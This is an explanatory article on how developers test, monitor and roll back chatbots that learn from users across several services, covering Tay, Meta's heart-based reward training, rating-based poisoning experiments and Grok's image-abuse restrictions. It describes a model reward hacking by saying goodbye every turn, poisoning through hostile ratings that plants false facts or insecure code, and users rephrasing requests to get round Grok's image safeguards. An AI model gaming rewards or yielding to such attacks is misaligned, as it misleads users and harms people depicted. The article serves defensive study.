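# Testing, monitoring and rolling back a learning chatbot that runs on several messaging and social services

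## What a learning chatbot is and how it runs on several services

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network that writes a reply by predicting one fragment of text at a time. A learning chatbot keeps changing after launch because of what its users do. The developer retrains the model on their conversations and reactions, or the software stores pieces of those conversations and uses them later. Microsoft's Tay, which the company pulled from Twitter within a day in 2016, is a notorious early example. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment, Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

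A learning chatbot often reaches people through several services, which are products such as X, WhatsApp or the developer's own app. A service can have several entry points, such as public replies, private chats, group chats and a search bar. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says that Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, is available in some countries in the search features, messaging features and feeds of Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

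Every worked example uses the same imaginary chatbot, which has 1,000,000 conversations a day. On a normal day, 0.1% of them are harmful, meaning that at least one reply breaks the developer's safety rules. The table applies that rate to every entry point, which is unrealistic but keeps the sums simple.

| Entry point | Conversations a day | Harmful conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 500,000 | 500 |
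| Private messenger | 300,000 | 300 |
| Group chats | 150,000 | 150 |
| Public replies | 50,000 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose a fault triples the rate of harmful conversations among public replies and nowhere else. Harmful conversations there rise from 50 to 150 a day, while the rate for the whole chatbot rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Because bystanders also read public replies, the count of conversations understates how many people the fault reaches.

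### From a user's message to the reply

On a social network, a user can tag the chatbot in a reply to ask whether a post is true, such as one saying that the city is about to end its night bus service.

The connector, the software that passes messages between a service and the chatbot, receives the question first. It may attach the post above, include a note that the reply will be public and set a limit on length. It also passes on whatever the service discloses about the user, which may include an age or may be only an account number. Routing software then chooses which servers, and sometimes which version of the model, will handle the request.

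Next, the question goes to a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages or conversations as harmful or acceptable. If the question passes, the software assembles the text that the model will receive. This text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In Meta's characters, according to Nie and colleagues, the character's own instructions and the conversation so far come next. The software may add entries from the learned state, which is what the chatbot has kept from use and stored outside its weights, such as a note that this user likes short answers. For a question about night buses, it would probably also run a search and paste in a page from the transport authority, which engineers call retrieval.

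The model then drafts a reply one fragment of text at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training sets, determine how probable each possible next fragment is for a given input. The serving software usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same input can produce two different replies. A safety classifier checks the draft. If the draft passes, the connector trims it, formats it and posts it under the question. The logs can record what the user does next, such as leaving a heart, giving a thumbs-down or asking a follow-up question, as a feedback signal, which is a user action that the developer treats as a sign of quality.

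An older public description, Meta's *AI systems that generate text* (2023), gives the same outline in five steps: prompt entry, safety check, generation, further processing, and delivery. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into nine layers, one of which is the weights. A fault can enter at any layer, and the user who sees the bad reply usually can't tell which one.

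### Three ways the behaviour changes

The chatbot may answer the same question about night buses differently next month, even if the facts have not changed. The developer may have retrained the model on user data, which gives it new weights. The learned state may have changed between retrainings, or the thread may contain different posts.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, provides a compact notation that covers both retraining and learned state. Write θ for the weights, s for the learned state and e for the experience available to learn from, such as conversations, ratings and corrections. Update number n is then

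(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is whatever procedure does the updating. It could be a training run lasting weeks or a few lines of code that save a note. If the developer leaves the weights alone, θ stays frozen and the update reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The model's numbers are then the same as before. The chatbot can still behave differently, because the software copies part of s into the model's input next time. For example, if a user mentions on Monday that she is vegetarian, the software saves the fact, and on Tuesday only she gets a different dinner suggestion. If the developer later trains the model on her conversation, θ changes, and whatever the model learned from it affects every user of the new weights.

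The two kinds of update also happen at very different rates. If the imaginary chatbot's developer retrains it every 30 days, it has 30 million conversations before its weights next change, and any of them could add something to s.

Learning with frozen weights is common. Most agents run on fixed models because continual retraining is expensive and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). That paper's system repeatedly retrieves a stored skill that fits the task, carries it out with the frozen model, then rewrites the skill using feedback. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested a similar design, in which an agent condenses each episode into written rules. Success rates rose over successive trials for both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, but stayed flat when the models ran without the memory. Each model also did better with the other's rules than with no memory. This suggests that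 replacing a faulty chatbot's model may not be enough to fix it, because the new model could still follow bad rules left in the memory.

Lessons from one use can also affect another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent with one shared memory, where a repair rule from one kind of program may later enter the prompts for another kind. A chatbot that keeps one memory for all its services runs the same risk. A joking manner that works well in group chats could turn up in a private conversation about an illness. However, all of this evidence comes from agents doing set tasks, and even they learn unevenly. In *Continual Learning Exam*, where the agents kept their stored state from task to task with frozen weights, the best system passed only 47.7% of the levels. None of these experiments measured how quickly a social chatbot's memory would change its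 behaviour.

The live context, c, covers the thread, the retrieved page and the chat so far. A reply depends on θ, s and c, but no update runs on c, and the thread stops affecting replies once it is no longer in the input. In 2023 Meta let users start afresh by typing a command that deleted a chatbot's copy of their chat history. A chatbot that turns nasty in a nasty thread has, strictly speaking, learned nothing, although it may look to the people in the thread as if it had. Context can easily become learning, however. If the software saves a summary of the thread as a memory, or the developer adds the thread to the next training set, that context becomes part of e.

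### Why one model behaves differently on each service

Measurements suggest that a chatbot can behave differently across entry points even when the same weights run behind all of them. The most useful measurements compare the company's own chat interface with the API, the channel through which programmers send text to the model directly. This is not quite the same as comparing two social services.

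Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the API and the chat interface to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied by task. It was about 0.3 points on school science questions. The result that matters most for a social chatbot came from a test of whether the model sides with whoever is describing a quarrel, even when the roles are reversed. The systems showed more of this bias through the chat interface, with a gap of about 12 points overall and 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

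Long conversations also show large gaps between the API and the chat interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a second model playing a user drawn to delusions, conspiracies or pseudoscience. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. So a developer cannot test through one and apply a fixed correction for the other. On psychological questionnaires, seven models gave less hostile answers through the API than through their interfaces (*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, 2026).

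The gap between API and web answers can also open up over time. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. By February 2026, the API average was still 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5, a drop that someone testing only through the API would have missed. Thirteen of the fifteen web answers were bare zeros, which Scarso and colleagues interpret as a breakdown rather than a change of judgement.

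Some of the causes are visible from outside, and the prompt is the easiest to see. Anthropic's apps place a system prompt before every conversation, but updates to it do not apply to the API, and chats with web search switched on use other versions, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, publishes prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot that replies on X. Even a one-line change to a prompt can make a product worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy to Claude Code, its coding tool. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool's code worse, and the company removed it four days later. This was one of three faulty changes that spring, each affecting a different part of the traffic, and none of them changed the API or the weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality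 Complaints* (2026).

System prompts probably do not explain all the differences between the chat interface and the API. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to API requests, replies became about as inconsistent as those in the chat interface, but the average absolute gap in accuracy barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not disclose whether the chat interface and the API use exactly the same weights, so it remains unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

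Context and length also differ by entry point. A public reply draws on strangers' posts, some of them hostile, while a private chat draws on one person's history, and in a group chat the model has to keep several speakers apart. A public reply may have room for only two sentences, so a caveat or helpline number that would fit in the app gets left out. Private chats can run for dozens of turns, and the model's behaviour changes along the way. In the chat-interface tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 of 20, so a test that stopped after three or four turns would miss the later decline.

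Services also differ in who encounters the chatbot. Users of the developer's own app chose to use it, while readers of a public thread may come across it without wanting to. The app can ask for a date of birth, but another company's messenger may not share any information about age, and a safeguard for teenagers does little if the chatbot cannot identify them. Sometimes the developer instead keeps the chatbot off a whole service. eSafety notes that Meta AI is absent from Messenger Kids, Meta's app for children.

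Even when two services have identical prompts and users, the machines running the model can differ. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own API and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a routing fault that began in August 2025 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. If the imaginary chatbot had the 16% rate in its app and the 0.0004% rate in the messenger for a whole day, the app would have 80,000 degraded conversations and the messenger about one, counting one request per conversation.

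### Evaluation, monitoring and rollback

Evaluation means giving a chatbot chosen inputs and scoring its replies, usually before an update reaches the public. Monitoring means watching live conversations for harm or falling quality, including faults that the tests didn't cover.

Rollback means returning a live system to an earlier release. A release is a complete, numbered combination of weights, system prompt, learned-state format, classifiers and connectors. It fixes the format of the learned state but not its contents, so restoring last month's weights, θ, does not remove anything users have since written to the learned state, s.

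## Deciding what the chatbot may learn from its users

Keeping bad training data out is usually easier than removing what the chatbot learned from it. Before the chatbot learns anything, the developer therefore needs to decide which user actions count as feedback, whose conversations and ratings to admit, how to filter them, and whether the result changes the weights or only the learned state. These decisions depend on one another. For example, a heart reaction is a fair sign of a good reply if it comes from a typical user, but worse than no signal if it comes from someone trying to teach the chatbot a lie.

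### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23, 2016, as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. It ran on Twitter and two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s racist millennial chatbot made a brief and cryptic return to Twitter*. The company had some grounds for confidence because about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, its earlier chatbot in China. Microsoft had also prepared Tay with filters, user studies with diverse groups and stress tests under a variety of conditions, according to its *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), posted two days after the launch.

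Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours online, or roughly 100 a minute. In some of them, it denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler or abused women. Word had spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan that the chatbot was easy to manipulate. Microsoft suspended the account, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. It admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one, and did not explain the vulnerability.

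A week after the launch, Tay came back by accident. A Microsoft representative said it had been "inadvertently activated on Twitter" during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. The system under test therefore had a working connection to a public account. According to *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016), the chatbot fell into a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. The account then went private.

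There is only thin evidence for the popular story that Twitter users taught Tay to be a Nazi. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reported at the time that the chatbot took in racist remarks as part of its learning and then produced them on its own. But many of the nastiest tweets were copies of users' own words, according to a report on Zeus News. Anyone could type "repeat after me" and Tay would post what followed. This requires no learning, because Tay is repeating part of the live context, c, in the notation used above, while θ and s can stay unchanged. Another feature let users have Tay circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and BuzzFeed News showed the result when someone supplied a picture of Hitler.

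Some of Tay's strange replies were not copied from users. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) took this for an error common in programs that build sentences from a large body of text, which can happen without any teaching by users. It also guessed that "repeat after me" was a fixed, hand-written rule. Another blog post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, credits the same analyst with tracing the rule to ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot responses. Both accounts come from outsiders, and Microsoft has not confirmed either.

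Microsoft promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and in its first statement after the failure it attributed some inappropriate responses to learning, according to Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016). The website also listed anonymised public data as Tay's main source, alongside material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the words "AI", "learning" and "smarter", but agreed that the system was built to reuse text from its users. Tay therefore probably picked up some material from conversations, though how much of the offensive output came from that material is unknown.

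The two faults need different repairs. Removing the repeat command would have fixed that fault, and checking each post before it went out might have, but stricter rules about training data would not.

### Choosing the feedback signals

A developer can treat many user actions as feedback. Nie and colleagues tried five for Meta's character chatbots: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. Silence is hard to interpret because a user who stops writing may be annoyed or may have the answer.

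*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained a model to earn hearts. Users of the Meta AI assistant can leave a heart on a reply by holding a finger on it, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. If each conversation with the imaginary chatbot contained five replies, it would send 5 million replies a day and receive about 5,000 hearts at that rate.

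The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. The link may not be causal, because people who already liked the assistant may have both given more hearts and been more likely to return.

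Training took two steps. First, the team assembled a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation and a label for whether the user had left a heart. They over-represented hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples. From this data they trained a reward model, a model that scores replies, to estimate

P[Love] = P(heart | conversation, reply)

In the second step, a larger model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. Every version weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and only the weight for hearts varied. The team then ran an A/B test, giving each version to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

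| Version | Weighting for hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both trained versions. The rises in hearts are small in absolute terms because hearts are so rare. They went from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in the moderate version and 1,280 in the other. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, which only just excludes zero. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens.

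The last column of the table shows a side effect. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The model therefore learned to say goodbye as well as to be friendly. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for instance to a user typing gibberish. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score through a feature that is associated with good replies but doesn't make them better.

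P[Love] was more successful as a forecast. The team used it to score ten earlier models' replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and each model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when that model went live. A developer could use such a score to stop an update that users would like less, but it should not be the only check. None of the ten models had trained directly on hearts, so the result does not show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it. The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, so a cheerful but wrong answer about the night buses might score very well.

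Meta's character team had similar trouble with thumbs-up and continued conversations. Both signals broadly agreed with the preferences of trained annotators, but Nie and colleagues found four biases in models that predict user signals:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward model then favours long answers over questions.
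- Users tend to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. This rewards flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after adding a thumbs-up signal to its training.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
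- The reward model gives too much importance to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The bias from uneven ratings is likely to get worse when a chatbot runs on several services. If people often leave hearts in the private messenger but almost never under public replies, a reward model trained on the pooled data could score messenger-style replies higher, and the next update would bring that style to public threads. Comparing replies only with others from the same service and the same kind of conversation should reduce the problem, but it leaves less data for each comparison.

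A failed release made the character team even more cautious. On user traffic, a reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in the live test active users used the chatbot 2.9% less. The team uses user signals only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for the training set, not as a direct reward, and relies mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

A model also learns from the conversations it is trained on, not only from ratings. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. Cleaning up the ratings will not prevent this if the conversations are left unchanged.

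### Whose data to admit

Who supplies the data depends on where the chatbot runs. In the developer's own app, each rating comes from an account with a history. Strangers who never spoke to the chatbot can leave a heart on its public replies, and an organised group can leave hundreds. Group chats include messages from people who did not choose to talk to a chatbot. If a service does not share users' ages, the developer cannot reliably exclude teenagers' conversations from training. A cautious developer would admit ratings from the app first and reactions to public replies last, if ever.

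*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested an assumption developers have often made, that one hostile user hardly matters because thousands of honest ratings will outweigh a few bad ones. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate replies, like any ordinary user, but could not write the replies or access the training data. The attacker used prompts that made the model produce a false statement some of the time, then approved the false replies and disapproved of the true ones. Deliberately feeding bad data to a system that learns is called poisoning.

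The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and the team cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Of the 2,000 rated training examples, 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The false fact was about an invented animal. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% after it, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have seen nothing wrong.

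Open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, gave a much weaker result. When asked what the animal was, the model went back to its original answer in tests with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. The false fact appeared only with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and then in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant and turned up in 60% of open-ended solutions with the standard 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace a fact it has learned with a new one.

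In a separate test of the attack's upper limit, the team let the attacker place finished examples directly in the training data. The model then chose the false fact in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures apply to a compromised employee or database and are little guide to what someone with a thumbs-up button can do.

Adding clean examples weakened the attack less than one might expect. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time before any attack, and still 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, probably because they all push the model in one direction while the honest ratings concern other subjects. The training method may matter too. The main results used KTO, which uses single good-or-bad ratings.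 With DPO, which uses pairs of replies, the reported figures for the invented animal were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper treats the effects as comparable.

All of this evidence comes from small models and small training sets. The imaginary chatbot would collect about 150,000 hearts in the 30 days between retrainings, and nobody has published a test of 100 hostile ratings at that scale on a current commercial model. Still, the result is enough to rule out relying on the volume of ratings alone as a defence.

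### Filters and their limits

Research on filtering out trolls predates today's assistants. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the American public and asked users for feedback on its replies. That same year, Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways of learning safely from a mix of helpful and hostile users in *Finding the helpers and ignoring the trolls*. Judging a user across many examples generally worked better than judging each example alone, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. Meta later trained an update on the public's conversations and feedback. Han and colleagues cite this update, BlenderBot 3x, as a forerunner of their own work.

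The most obvious filter is a safety classifier that discards harmful conversations before training. It catches slurs and threats, but not false claims about an animal or a stock index. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] learned to penalise valid refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is right. Filtering the training data with a light safety classifier helped only marginally. The team gave up on heavy filtering and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this penalty.

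Developers can cap how much any one source contributes. Nie and colleagues remove near-duplicate prompts and then limit each character to 3% of the conversations, which keeps a few famous characters from dominating the training. A user can still spread hostile ratings over many characters, so a developer worried about poisoning also needs a cap per user.

Without a cap, an attacker could get 200 ratings into the imaginary chatbot's next training set by submitting seven a day from one account for 30 days. With a cap of five ratings per account, the same attack would take 40 accounts. That would stop an impatient lone troll, but an organised group like the one that went after Tay could supply 40 accounts in an afternoon. Running on several services weakens the cap further, because someone with accounts on three services can contribute fifteen ratings instead of five unless the developer can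 tell that the accounts belong to the same person. Removing near-duplicates helps against lazy attackers, but Hillel and colleagues found that varied wording worked at least as well as a single template.

Trust scores go further by giving less influence to users with a bad record. The 2022 troll research supports the idea, but scoring depends on seeing the same user several times. A new account has no record, and a patient attacker can build a good one first. Scores are also hard to carry over between services, since someone with years of history in the app may look like a newcomer on X.

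Another option is to hold new data for a while before the chatbot learns from it. This gives moderators time to spot a campaign and other users time to report it. A one-day delay would have been longer than Tay's whole run, so its operators could have discarded everything users sent before Tay learned from it, although the repeat command would still have worked. But there is little measured evidence that delay helps. The memory system in *Learning on the Job* lets its agent save lessons only after a task has ended and feedback has arrived, to avoid storing mistakes the agent made confidently, but the experiment did not compare this with saving lessons immediately.

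That leaves human review, which is expensive and less decisive than it sounds. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Reward models trained on only the unanimous judgements did no better than models trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair, and both agreed with unanimous test answers about 71% of the time. Agreement mattered much more in the test set, where training appeared to bring an improvement of about four percentage points when all three annotators had agreed, but none when the answers came from single annotators. Extra reviewers may therefore be more useful for the test set than for the training set. However, these annotators judged how engaging a reply was, and factual accuracy may need stricter agreement.

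Reviewers also cannot read every reply. If one person can judge 500 replies a day, the imaginary chatbot would need 10,000 people to cover all 5 million replies, but only ten to cover the 5,000 that receive hearts. It is therefore practical to review every reply before it becomes a positive example. The reviewers would probably catch the repeated goodbyes, but they might well approve a plausible false headline unless they have time to check it.

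### Changing the weights or only the learned state

The last choice is where to store the lessons. *Learning on the Job* measured how much an agent with frozen weights can gain from rules it writes for itself. The agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents throughout. In one condition, it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

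Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned from the verdict alone, and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only with corrections, improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. But after solving a task, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts alone and 65% of the time with corrections.

These are substantial gains for a system that never retrains its model, but the conditions were favourable because the feedback was always right and the same tasks recurred. Each experimental condition also ran only once, and the company behind the study was testing its own memory product, Spark. A social chatbot receives no definite feedback on whether a joke or a consoling message succeeded. If the developer used hearts as that feedback, the biases described above would enter the memory too.

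The stronger argument for frozen weights is that they make it easier to find and remove what the chatbot has learned. A lesson in Spark is a piece of text with a title and a question that helps the agent find it later, and the rules in the experiment state what to do in a given situation. If a false fact about an invented animal got in, a reviewer could search for the animal's name, read the rule and delete it, and the next conversation would run without it. A false fact in the weights is spread over billions of numbers, tests of general ability may not reveal it, and removing it usually requires further training or restoring older weights. The experiment did not test deletion, so this advantage is inferred from the design.

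A false lesson could also survive in a merged or generalised version after someone deletes the original. Spark automatically merges duplicate lessons and writes new ones by generalising from groups of old ones, and no human checked the results in the experiment. To find the surviving versions, the developer needs a record of which conversations each lesson came from.

A false lesson in a shared memory can also reach every service within minutes, long before the next retraining. The developer can reduce this risk by letting each conversation write only to that user's own memory, and by holding anything meant for the shared memory until a person has read it.

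## Setting safeguards for public replies, private chats, groups and separate apps

Users can ask the chatbot for something harmful however carefully its training data was chosen, so the developer needs rules about what the chatbot may do and software that enforces them at every entry point. Some rules should be the same everywhere, while others should depend on who will read the reply and how much the developer knows about the person asking.

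### How the entry points differ

The table compares the imaginary chatbot's four entry points. Services vary in the details, and only some messengers use end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and recipients to read a message.

| | Public replies | Private messenger | Group chats | Developer's own app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the reply | Anyone who opens the thread | The user | Every member | The user, and anyone with a shared link |
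| Age and identity | An account name, rarely an age | A phone number or account, rarely an age | Little about most members | Whatever the developer asks for or checks |
| History available | The thread | The user's earlier chats | Recent messages from several people | The user's chats, files and memories |
| Who can delete a reply | The developer and the service's owner | The user, on their own device; sometimes the developer | Each member, on their own device; sometimes an administrator | The user and the developer |
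| What end-to-end encryption hides, if the service uses it | Nothing, because the thread is public | The chat from the messenger's owner, but not from the developer | The same, and possibly members' other messages from the chatbot | Nothing from the developer, who receives every message |
| Who controls access | The service's owner | The messenger's owner | The messenger's owner and the group's administrators | The developer and the app stores |

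Public replies need the strictest content rules because they reach people who never chose to use the chatbot, as Grok's antisemitic posts on X did in July 2025. The developer can have the safety classifier block drafts there at a lower level of suspicion than in the app. This would block fairly few harmless answers. If the stricter setting wrongly blocked an answer in one of every hundred conversations, public replies would lose 500 answers a day, whereas the app would lose 5,000. In a group, everyone reads the reply to one member's request, so the chatbot should answer only when addressed and should avoid personal remarks about the other members.

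If a service does not share ages, the developer has to assume that any user might be a child and set the default rules accordingly. The app can relax those rules for users who pass an age check.

Public replies also need to protect what users have said in private. If someone tells the chatbot about an illness in the app and later tags the chatbot in a public thread, a reply tailored to the illness would reveal it to strangers. The simplest protection is to ensure that the connectors for public replies and groups never load private memories. This is safer than telling the model to keep them secret, because the model cannot leak text it never received. In long private chats, trouble can build up over many turns, so the classifier needs to look at the whole conversation as well as the latest message.

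Where developers cannot reliably delete a reply, they should check the complete text before sending it. Many apps display a reply while the model is still writing it, which is acceptable if the app can withdraw the text a second later, but a messenger may have delivered it to twenty phones by then. For public replies, the connector should save each post's ID so that developers can find and delete a bad batch.

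If encryption prevents a messenger's owner from reading chats, the chatbot's developer is responsible for checking them for abuse. Only the developer can run a classifier on the messages, because its software receives them. The developer should also offer its own way to report a reply.

The developer needs a separate off switch for each connector, since asking another company to disable an account could take hours. The developer also has to plan for that company cutting off the chatbot without being asked.

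### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

In January 2026 xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, tightened Grok's image rules in public replies before doing so elsewhere. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which presents the findings of an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law for businesses, describes three ways to reach Grok. Tagging the @Grok account in a thread on X produced a public reply. The Grok tab inside X, and Grok's separate app and website, produced results that other people could open only with a link. From July 2025, all three used the same image model, Grok Imagine.

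On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an edit button to images on X, including images that other people had posted. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real people, sometimes with innocuous words such as "floss" in their requests. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. X and xAI said they started their crisis protocol on December 28, but they took more than ten days to introduce the main technical limits.

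On January 9, Grok began telling people on X that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. TechSpot reported the same day that the limit covered only requests made in public replies. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the X app, and the separate Grok app was open to everyone.

The companies date the subscriber limit to January 8. They told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on the same day they also stopped the public @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. They said they did not extend that block to the Grok tab or the separate app and website until January 14, six days later.

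X's public announcement of January 14 was narrower. X said the Grok account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block all users from generating such images through the account or the Grok tab, but only where this is illegal. Matthews (2026) pointed out in The Washington Times that the announcement did not mention the separate website.

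Tests over the next day found gaps almost everywhere. On January 15, The Washington Times could still alter images on X with the edit button and a free account, possibly because the button led to Grok's own website. According to TechSpot, reporters at The Verge could still undress pictures of real women in Britain with free X and Grok accounts, often just by rephrasing the request. Paul Bouchaud of the European non-profit AI Forensics told Wired that a request to put a person in a bikini still worked on Grok's site, which also produced nudity that Grok on X would not.

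The restrictions had an effect on X. AI Forensics had analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that this share had fallen below 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of the fall must have come before the announcement of January 14, and the limits on public replies are the most likely cause. But the share of images on X doesn't measure how many people made elsewhere.

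The gaps lasted for months. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a later test in which a reporter got Grok to undress pictures of himself in the app, in the chat on X and on the website, which did not require an account. Social Media Today reported that, months after the January changes, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links to images and videos on Grok's site and found that dozens led to sexualised material, some made without the subject's consent.

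### The companies' reasons and the criticism

xAI limited image tools to subscribers to keep anonymous users from abusing them, according to DW. A subscriber has a payment card on file, so the company can identify an offender more easily. Critics doubted that this would work. Henry Ajder, a specialist in deepfakes, noted that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identification helps only after someone has made the picture, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Ashley St. Clair, whom users had targeted with such images, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

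The companies also argued that users are mainly responsible for what they generate, and that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the first argument because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool. It answered the second by finding that they had released the editing feature without properly assessing the risks. xAI had itself rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

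That assessment covered Grok in general but not the @Grok account. xAI saw no need to assess the account separately because it considered the account only another way to reach existing functions. The Canadian office disagreed because @Grok shows its pictures to everyone who can see the thread, and most of the reported abuse happened there. The European Union requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. A developer can avoid such gaps by writing a separate risk assessment for each entry point, even if the same model is behind them all.

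### What regulators had decided by December 2026

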